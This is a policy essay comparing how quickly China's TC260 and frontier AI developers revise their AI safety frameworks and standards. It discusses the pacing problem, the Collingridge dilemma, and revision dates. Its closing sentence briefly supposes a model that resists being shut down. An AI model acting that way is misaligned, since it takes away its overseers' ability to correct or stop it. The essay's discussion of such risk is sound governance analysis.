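# Can government standard-setters keep pace with frontier AI?

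## Who writes safety rules for frontier AI, and what would keeping pace mean?

Critics of public rule-making argue that government standard-setters are too slow and know too little to set safety duties for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, released or unreleased). Defenders reply that the companies now writing their own safety policies revise them when it suits their business.

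Governments and companies are both already writing safety rules for frontier AI. China's most prominent government author is TC260, a national standards committee that has published three versions of an AI safety framework since 2024. The best-known company documents come from the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All of these authors address weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI systems. Their documents differ a good deal in who has to obey them, and comparing dates means little until that is clear.

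### TC260 and the bodies above it

TC260, or National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is part of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the state body for national standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute serves as its secretariat. The *Cyber Policy Portal Database* from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, dates TC260's founding to 15 April 2002 and lists it under an older name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, which some official announcements still use. TC260 had published over 400 national standards by April 2026 and had more than 80 in development, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

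TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, has a lot of control over it. A meeting agenda that SESEC (2026) published lists Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, as the committee's chairman. This is probably why descriptions of TC260 vary. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under the CAC, while the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions places it under SAC and stresses that it is not a regulator. Both are partly right, since the CAC supplies much of the direction for a committee that is formally SAC's. The CAC and other regulators have the power to enforce AI rules, and they refer to TC260's specifications when they do so.

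Companies also take part in the committee's work. In spring 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI security, led by the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The second version of TC260's AI framework lists Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements. Government and company authors are therefore less distinct than they appear in the dispute, because companies help to write TC260's texts, although they don't have the final say.

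### From advice to law in China

Chinese documents on AI safety form a ladder, with advice at the bottom and law at the top.

| Document | Who issues it | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | None |
| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | None of its own, though a regulator may build a scheme on it |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities, from a committee's draft | Voluntary, though regulators can refer to it |
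| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State standards authorities, from a committee's draft | Compulsory |
| Regulation, such as CAC "measures" | The CAC, sometimes with other ministries | Binding |

The AI Safety Governance Framework, or TC260 Framework, has the lowest level of authority. The CAC called it a "technical document" of the committee when announcing version 2.0, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The national computer emergency response centre drew it up with research institutes and companies. Geopolitechs likened the first version to a toolbox. Sheehan and Singer agree that the Framework is not binding, but they think it may preview later standards and regulations. They point to the method for grading AI risks introduced in version 2.0. Ten days after that version was released, TC260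 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on the same subject. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades, which run from low risk to extremely serious risk.

Practice guides are short-form advice on laws, standards and current problems. TC260 adopted rules for drafting and managing them in October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*. A guide can matter more than its status implies. In March 2026 the secretariat issued a draft guide on the security of internet-connected cameras, intended as the basis for testing under a planned CAC labelling scheme. Within weeks, a TC260 working group was discussing a proposal to base a national standard on it.

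China's Standardization Law encourages companies to use recommended standards but does not compel them. One such standard, GB/T 45654, covers the security of generative AI services. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of 300 legitimate questions. The pressure to comply comes from regulators, since a company that needs the goodwill of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has an obvious reason to treat these voluntary thresholds as requirements.

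By law, companies may not sell or provide products and services that fall short of a mandatory standard. TC260 is developing two such standards for AI, both described by SESEC. The first accompanies the CAC's measures on "anthropomorphic" services (AI that interacts with users in a humanlike way). The CAC issued those measures in April 2026, and leaders of the working group expect the standard to be approved in April 2027. The second covers AI agents (software that carries out tasks by operating other programs and tools). The CAC proposed it, and the state-owned operator China Mobile leads the drafting. Some participants object that nobody has settled what counts as an agent, and that binding rules at this stage could hinder innovation.

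These cases suggest that documents do not move through the levels of legal force in order. The standard for humanlike services follows a regulation, and the one for agents is due to be mandatory from the start. The levels still matter for any claim about speed, because when TC260 publishes a new version of its Framework, developers' legal duties don't change until a standard or regulation adopts the new content, if one ever does.

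### What a developer framework is

A developer framework is a company's own published policy on assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, concerns a model that could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have stricter security and stronger protections against misuse in place before it releases a model that crosses this threshold. Eight of the twelve also set conditions under which they would halt development.

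Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Its "High" threshold calls for safeguards before release, and its "Critical" threshold also calls for them during development. According to METR, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for automating machine-learning research, and for misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions.

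The companies differ in who approves changes to their safety policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can also call for outside review of the company's risk reports. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a person they designate decides. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and may decide without them. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision afterwards, but this is a weaker check than Anthropic's because a change can go through without the board acting. It is less clear who approves a new version at Google DeepMind.

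Safety frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, though it leaves much of the content to them. OpenAI meets this requirement with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework and also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. OpenAI has committed to publishing any material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it released the document in May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the RSP. The two companies can therefore still rewrite the RSP and the Preparedness Framework through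 their own internal procedures.

### Four delays

Whether standard-setters keep pace depends on at least four separate delays between the appearance of a new model ability and an improvement in safety. Someone has to notice the ability, the standard-setter has to agree on a text about it, the text has to come into force, and developers have to act on it.

OpenAI took days to notice a possible new risk in Astra, a model it had not yet released, but longer to agree on revised safety rules. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the preceding few days. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.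 The rewrite was still in progress on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was also still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for safe training.

OpenAI acted without waiting for the new wording. By mid-August it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. Although the old text was out of date in its details, it gave OpenAI some basis for this, because its default at the Critical level was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

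By design, public and company authors differ most in the third delay. Anthropic commits to publishing a new RSP on or before the day it takes effect, so a change can be in force as soon as it is published. TC260's standards go through more stages. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) gives projects labels such as "under drafting" and "under public comment", and a finished standard still needs approval and a start date. The third delay has no end point for the TC260 Framework, because a non-binding document never comes into force.

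As for the fourth, even a company that writes its own rules can be late in meeting them. Anthropic's first RSP required a round of model tests every three months. In October 2024, the company reported finishing its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was trivial, but the episode shows that a company that writes its own rule can close a gap between the rule and its conduct by changing either one.

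An invented example combines all four. Suppose AI models learn to imitate a customer's voice well enough to talk bank staff into resetting passwords. A company spots this in its own tests within a week, agrees on a new rule three weeks later and puts it into force the same day, but then needs 14 months to build a safeguard that works. A standards committee learns of the problem only after five months, when criminals are exploiting it. The committee spends four months writing a standard and six more bringing it into force, and developers comply on the first day because they could not otherwise sell their product. Both routes take about 15 months, but anyone who compared only the dates on the two documents would conclude that the company took one month and the committee nine.

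### Measuring revisions

Publication dates are still the most plentiful evidence. They give the revision interval, which is the time between one published version of a document and the next. Anthropic's two most recent versions of the RSP, for example, are 43 days apart. Anyone can calculate this figure, but it is easy to read too much into it. A long interval may mean that the author was slow or that nothing needed changing, and a short one may mean that the author was alert or that the previous version had mistakes in it.

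Drafting time runs from the decision to write or revise a document to its publication. It comes closer to what critics of slow government have in mind, but authors seldom announce when they decided to start. It also can't be inferred from the revision interval, because a committee that publishes every September may have spent six weeks or eleven months on the text, and authors can begin the next version before the last one is published.

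A substantive revision is a new version that changes what the author must do or when, rather than clarifying or correcting the wording. TC260 writes for others, so its revisions are substantive if they change what developers are to do. Without this distinction, an author could appear to keep pace by making trivial edits. Authors sometimes describe substantive revisions as minor, so the label alone isn't enough to classify them. Anthropic called version 2.2 of the RSP a "minor revision", and it changed only one footnote. But the change removed sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled people within the company, from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to protect against. That counts as substantive here because it narrowed a duty. The company also presented version 2.1 as "minor updates", but that version counts as substantive because it created a duty by adding a new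 threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

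## Why might a government rule-writer fall behind?

The case against public rule-writers is older than frontier AI. Scholars worked most of it out while writing about nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet, and the people who now apply it to AI have mainly added evidence of how fast models improve. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The abilities of the best models change within months.
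2. Public rules take longer than that, because officials have to consult, reach agreement and put the text through legal review.
3. The most important facts, such as what an unreleased model can do, sit inside the companies.
4. Governments find it hard to withdraw a rule that turns out to be wrong.
5. Therefore, detailed public duties will be stale or misdirected.

AI models improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also gives an example of how rules can become outdated. Some current rules base a developer's obligations on the amount of computing power used to train its model. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power while the model works on an answer, so a threshold based on training may now miss models that deserve attention.

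OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes frontier AI as needing "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate". This is useful evidence from a developer that developers hold knowledge governments lack. But "state" here means a US state, and OpenAI was arguing for federal testing, so the passage doesn't support the conclusion that a government rule-writer would fall behind.

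A government may also be slow to withdraw bad rules. Adam Thierer, writing for the Washington think tank AEI (2022), listed "the near-permanence of regulation" among the reasons governments struggle with new technology. The law professor Gregory Dickinson gives an example in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to stop sophisticated hackers from breaking into government systems. Ten years later it extended the law to practically every computer connected to the internet. Once most people had a computer at work, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that an employee who checked private email against company policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court didn't reject that reading until 2021.

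### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and standards meant to govern it. Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, whose 2011 work on the subject is still cited by writers on AI, said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In biotechnology, according to Dickinson, the gap has left regulators either applying outdated statutes or improvising with guidance documents. Even *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which is hopeful about how well law adapts through amendment and interpretation, expects the problem to return with AI systems that are very different from today's.

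Legal scholars attribute part of the slowness to "ossification", a term Dickinson traces to a 1992 article by Thomas McGarity. American agencies have to carry out so many analyses and internal reviews, and prepare so carefully for lawsuits, that they often avoid making rules at all. These burdens slow binding American rules, but they apply only partly to TC260, because its Framework is not binding and so gives a court little to review.

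Marchant's own remedy for the pacing problem, soft law, also makes the theory harder to use against TC260. Soft law means guidelines, codes and similar norms that set expectations without being directly enforceable. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant borrows Churchill's line about democracy and says that soft law may be the worst form of governance "except for all the others". The TC260 Framework is soft law, and so, for the most part, are the developers' own frameworks. A critic who applies the pacing problem to the TC260 Framework therefore has to show that the committee is slow, not just that legislatures are.

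The other classic text is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In one of his examples, manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

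If a government could pass a rule overnight, the pacing problem would disappear, but Collingridge's dilemma would remain. The government still wouldn't know what to write in a technology's early years, and later it would still face industries and habits built around the technology. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) misses this difference when it treats the dilemma as "simply a restatement" of the pacing problem.

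The dilemma also doesn't support waiting. Dickinson would let new technology proceed until it demonstrably causes harm and leave the courts to respond, but Collingridge expected control to be expensive by then. He preferred decisions that are easy to reverse. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended taking small steps, keeping several technical options open and continuing to look for mistakes after a decision. Rule-writers could apply this advice by drafting rules that are easy to correct, so they have some control over how hard a bad rule is to withdraw.

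### Who applies the argument to frontier AI

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because methods for testing models go out of date within months. At the time, Anthropic was asking legislators to require disclosure and little else.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed the point in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He also cited Hayek and Collingridge, and drew on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, he wrote, 95% of its compliance effort may go to requirements that hardly matter, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. The 95% looks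 like an illustration, since he gives no data for it. A company can change its list, he added, but "this is much harder with legislation".

Yet Amodei wrote the essay to ask for binding regulation. He wants compulsory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release, along the lines of American aviation safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside it, describes policymaking as "built for a slower world" and concludes that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. On Amodei's account, nobody in 2023 and 2024 could say exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. By mid-2026 he thought that governments were as slow as ever but that the risks had become clear enough to regulate.

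OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been more resistant to government approval. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it", though he said it could be helpful. Senator Ted Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation" at the same hearing, as IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* reports. Neither man's objection depends on government being slow, since someone who fears that rules will hold the industry back would object to a fast standard-setter at least as much as to a slow one.

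*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, takes the pacing problem seriously and says that uncertainty about future risks, "even among developers themselves", makes it worse. Scholars who accept the problem disagree about how the law should respond. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that AI systems are too opaque and autonomous for general principles alone, and call for rules specific to the technology.

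That disagreement comes partly from the different harms each side has in mind. Dickinson's examples from AI include defamation, deceptive website design and deepfakes, where a court can often award damages afterwards, but damages are a poor remedy for an engineered pandemic.

### Being slow and being ignorant

Sceptics argue that government rule-writers are too slow and know too little, and either claim could be true without the other. A committee of experts could understand a new risk within a week and still need two years to agree on a text, while a committee that published every month could get the risks wrong each time.

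The remedies differ as well. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that Altman was asking Congress for more money and scientists for AI testing at the Commerce Department, while urging lawmakers not to require government approval of new models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes strengthening CAISI, the department's centre for AI standards, as the main federal institution for frontier safety. More scientists would help officials understand models, but wouldn't shorten a legal review. Shortening consultation would get rules written faster but could make them worse, because consultation is one way officials learn what companies know.

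The reason a rule-writer lacks information also matters. A disclosure law can largely close the gap when a company has test results that officials lack, but letting the company write the rules instead doesn't help when nobody has the answer. In February 2026, Anthropic described a case where nobody knew. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

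Dickinson relies on a more radical version of the knowledge claim, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. It holds that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals, who may not be able to put it into words, so no central authority could ever collect it. This is a good reason to doubt that a ministry could choose the right balance of risk and convenience for everyone who uses AI. The argument is weaker for the dangerous abilities of frontier models, because a handful of companies hold most of what is known about them, and a government can ask those companies. The theory can't establish whether real committees know enough, so answering that question requires evidence.

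*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, draws a distinction similar to Collingridge's between knowing enough about a risk to choose a response and having the legal and practical means to carry it out. Governments have done well with new technologies whose dangers work in familiar ways, such as known pollutants from a new kind of factory. The article argues that they have also managed nuclear power and civil aviation well, even though experts could not fully calculate the risks. In those industries, a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems, and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

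The article lists "weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest things to manage, and frontier AI fits that description well. But very few companies can train a frontier model, which makes them easier for a government to monitor, at least until others catch up or the models spread.

### Which duties go out of date

The sceptics are right about detailed technical rules. A law that required developers to use a particular quick test of biological knowledge would have become nearly useless once most new models passed it. Companies have the same problem. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for more distant capability levels because it had come to see doing so as "overly rigid".

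A duty stated as an outcome can last much longer. Suppose a law forbids developers to release a model that gives an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. New testing methods don't make the law obsolete, because it names no test. Legal theorists would call this law a standard, like a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, as opposed to a rule, like a posted speed limit. This meaning of "standard" is different from the technical standards that TC260 drafts. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's point that rules take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and enforce.

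For frontier AI, an outcome duty thus avoids much of the speed problem, but the knowledge problem returns when the duty is enforced. Somebody has to decide whether the help was serious, and Anthropic has had trouble telling whether its own models had passed its own thresholds. Broad wording can also cause trouble, as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's language about exceeding "authorized access" did. That language was vague rather than overly technical.

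Procedural duties are easier for a legislature to write, because it can order developers to test their models, publish the results and report accidents without knowing which tests will be best in two years. Anthropic's 2025 proposal was of this kind, and the sceptical argument hardly applies to it. The danger is that companies will comply only in form. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that environmental impact assessments have often become largely procedural exercises instead of guiding decisions about risk.

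Even procedural laws contain some details that can become outdated, because they must specify whom they cover. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that thresholds based on training compute, such as the first of these, may be becoming less useful. Legislators can schedule regular reviews of such numbers, as Anthropic suggested in 2025, or leave them to a separate document that officials can revise more easily, though this works only if the document is ready on time.

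### What slowness can buy

Some of the delay in public rule-making is deliberate. Amodei accepts that governments often move slowly for good reasons, because they have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. *Regulatory Markets*, a proposal for governing AI, points out that modern societies settle trade-offs through law and politics that are "ultimately accountable to citizens". A company's executives can quickly decide among themselves how much risk the public should bear from a new model. A legislature may take longer partly because it hears from people who would bear that risk, a step the company's procedure leaves out. This defence covers only the time officials actually spend consulting, not the eight months a draft might sit in a queue.

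Stable rules also help those who must follow them. Dickinson, who is skeptical of new regulation, argues that predictable law encourages investment because people can plan around it. Predictable rules help safety work for the same reason. A developer that needs a year to build a secure facility will struggle if the requirements change every two months, and might reasonably wait for the next version before starting.

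The difficulty of changing a law makes mistakes harder to fix, but it also protects the public by keeping good rules in place. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) compares soft law to sandcastles, which are quick to make but don't last, and hard law to skyscrapers, which are durable, expensive and inflexible. In 2025 Anthropic argued for legislation on the grounds that putting disclosure into law would stop companies from withdrawing it as their models became more powerful.

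Lagging behind may also do limited damage if the rule-writer eventually catches up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that environmental controls have generally caught up with growth. The article counts this as success only if the environment can absorb the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. A regulator that acts two years late on AI-assisted fraud can still prevent most future cases, but it can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it around the world.

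Another way to close the gap is to slow the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop to AI development but proposes legislation to control its pace, including "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Anthropic has begun to take some steps voluntarily. Limiting the whole American industry would require an act of Congress, though, and legislators would have to pass it before the slowdown could give them more time.

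## How quickly does China's TC260 revise its documents?

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It usually takes longer with documents that carry more legal weight. Its rules for generative AI services took two years to go from a first public draft to a national standard in force, and its compulsory standard for AI agents isn't due until the end of 2027.

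### A version every September

The three versions of the Framework appeared on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, at intervals of 53 and 52 weeks. All three dates fell in China's national cybersecurity week, a yearly publicity campaign. TC260 released version 1.0 at the week's main forum in Guangzhou, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), and version 3.0 at the opening ceremony, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

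The timing almost certainly comes from the event, since new AI abilities don't arrive at 52-week intervals. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) instead attributes the revision to a year of advances in planning, memory and reasoning, and to AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The CAC gave a similar reason for version 2.0. These reasons plausibly explain why the content changed, but not why it was ready in the same week each year.

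The Framework may be meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. Sheehan and Singer infer this from TC260's choice to release version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before United Nations meetings where China launched a different AI initiative.

If TC260 waits until September to revise the Framework, an ability that emerges in October may be left out for eleven months. In an interview with the state broadcaster, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, dates the shift from chatbots to agents to the end of 2025. By his dating, TC260 took about nine months to list the risks of agents separately, though version 2.0 had already defined the term.

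A fixed date also helps because TC260's staff don't have to show that the technology has changed enough to justify a new version, and can't put off an awkward revision by arguing that it hasn't. But the record covers only two intervals, and no emergency has yet been serious enough to show whether TC260 would publish a version of the Framework ahead of schedule.

### Who drafted the three versions

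The official announcements of versions 2.0 and 3.0 don't include the date drafting began, but each version probably took less than a year, unless work on it started before the previous version came out.

A different body seems to have organised the work on each version. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 led the first and gathered views from across China's AI community. The national computer emergency response centre led the second, according to both Geopolitechs and MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). For the third, Xinhua reports that TC260 brought together companies and institutions, including the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre.

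The CAC guided the second and third versions, and Geopolitechs says it "orchestrated" the release of the first. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reports that Gao Lin, a senior CAC official, called version 1.0 one of the government's "landmark achievements". Because the regulator is so closely involved, missing a September release would be embarrassing, and that probably does more to keep releases on time than any procedure inside TC260.

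The drafters also work from a stable outline. Every version classifies risks, then lists technical responses and broader governance measures. Keeping this structure makes an annual update easier, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 still changed what TC260 asks developers to do. Version 2.0 reorganised its advice around the stages of an AI system's life and set out more than 30 measures, such as ensuring that developers can return to an earlier version of a system. Version 3.0 includes a nine-page appendix in Chinese on managing the risks of agents.

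Wen describes three versions in three years as "small steps, quick runs", a common Chinese phrase for progress through frequent, modest changes. Li Yangchun, an official at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, goes further in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) and credits the Framework's approach with keeping it in step with the technology. His academy helped to write version 3.0, so he is describing his own institution's work. Wen's more modest description fits the dates better, because a yearly document can't literally keep step with models that improve from month to month.

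Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that the CAC had become cautious about new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. On this view, TC260 can revise the Framework quickly partly because it has little legal force. Wen thinks the Framework may still matter in practice, since regulators can judge companies against it.

### From technical document to national standard

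TC260's rules for generative AI services allow a closer comparison because the committee covered the same subject in two kinds of document. It first posted *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) on 11 October 2023. The public had two weeks to comment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

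The final text, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), is numbered TC260-003 and dated 29 February 2024, 141 days after the draft. TC260 formally unveiled it on 4 March. As a technical document it had no legal force of its own, but SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes it as supporting the Interim Measures, China's binding regulation on generative AI services.

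Turning TC260-003 into a national standard took much longer. The draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), came out on 17 May 2024 and was open for comment until 22 July, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The authorities issued the final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025. It appeared on TC260's website on 30 June and took effect on 1 November.

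The national standard took 343 days to go from public draft to issue, and another 190 to enter into force. The whole process, from the first draft of TC260-003 to the standard's entry into force, took 752 days.

The national standard took 202 days longer than TC260-003 to go from public draft to final version, even though its drafters had a finished text to build on. Its consultation lasted 66 days instead of 14, which accounts for 52 of the extra days. The other 150 came after comments closed, when the committee and the state standards authorities revised, reviewed and approved the text. The dates don't show how long each of these steps took.

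Some of the extra time improved the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated both the draft and the final text (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). CSET found much more detail in the final text, including procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. It also doubted that the authorities could enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often. The 66 days between the standard's issue and its appearance on TC260's website are harder to defend, because deliberation had already ended.

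Companies could work from TC260-003 for almost 20 months before the national standard took effect in November 2025. The national standard is based on TC260-003, so the two overlap heavily. Dating China's response from November 2025 therefore exaggerates the delay, although TC260-003, which dates from March 2024, has lower formal status.

The case is limited evidence about frontier AI, however. According to CSET's summary of the 2024 draft, the standard is mainly meant to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The list of forbidden topics changes more slowly than models' capabilities, so a two-year process does less harm here than it would for a standard on, say, AI systems that can break into computer networks by themselves.

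### The mandatory standard for agents

The planned mandatory standard on the security of AI agents is closer to the frontier. The Standardization Administration of China set out the plan in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice dated 27 June that the Chinese press reported only in late July. The project (20263116-Q-252) has an 18-month cycle, which puts the deadline at the end of December 2027.

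The standard for agents has the longest schedule of the 29 mandatory standards in the notice. A new standard for electric wheelchairs has eight months, and one for heated tobacco products has 16. The Standardization Administration tells every drafting team to consult widely and finish on time.

The standard will apply to agents offered to the public, according to 宜's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), a newspaper report carried by Xinhua. The drafters intend to turn broad safety principles into requirements that a laboratory can test, giving regulators a legal basis for supervising agents and deciding which may enter the market. That may help explain the schedule, since a compulsory standard has to specify what an agent must do to pass, while an advisory document can just tell developers to keep agents under control.

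By early December 2026 the project was five months old, and no draft for public comment seems to have appeared. Even if the drafters meet their deadline, companies will probably get time to prepare before the standard binds them. If the gap between issue and entry into force is the same as it was for GB/T 45654, the standard would take effect in July 2028. If TC260 keeps updating its Framework every September, it will have published one more version by then.

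In the spring, participants complained that nobody had agreed on what counts as an agent. That obstacle shrank in May 2026, when the CAC and two other government bodies defined an agent as an intelligent system able to perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. But Zhao Jingwu wrote in Legal Daily on 4 December (*合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, 2026) that the industry's technical approaches, business models and division of labour have yet to settle. The drafters therefore face Collingridge's dilemma, since they must fix binding requirements before they know which designs will last.

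Regulators may not wait for the standard before they supervise agents. A new five-year plan for China's digital development, which Zhao also discusses, calls for better procedures to assess agents and register them with the authorities. Officials could start using such procedures well before 2028, presumably with one of the documents that TC260 produces more quickly as their reference.

### Practice guides as the fast channel

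TC260 can respond to a new problem without waiting for September by publishing a practice guide. Its guidance on AI agents came out almost as soon as the mandatory standard had been approved as a project. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* (2026) records guidelines on deploying and using agents, dated 1 July 2026, four days after the date on the plan for the mandatory standard.

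Four weeks later, TC260 published a draft guide on how agents interact. The consultation ran from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026). The committee had also allowed two weeks for consultation on TC260-003 in 2023. By mid-September 2026, less than three months into the 18 allotted to the mandatory standard, TC260 had published guidelines, a draft guide and a new Framework that all dealt with agents.

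Another guide, on responding to AI emergencies, came out on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the Framework. Based on its reference number, 202515A, it appears to be the fifteenth practice guide of that year. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the guide sorts incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, grades them on four levels of severity, and describes how a company should prepare, respond and report to regulators.

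TC260 published this guide quickly, but it covers little about the risks of frontier AI. Concordia AI found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. It thought the procedures could still be useful later, because companies that have practised reporting a data leak will have some of the people and channels they would need in a worse emergency. That is plausible, but an emergency plan for a leaked database would need a lot of rewriting to handle a model that resists being shut down.

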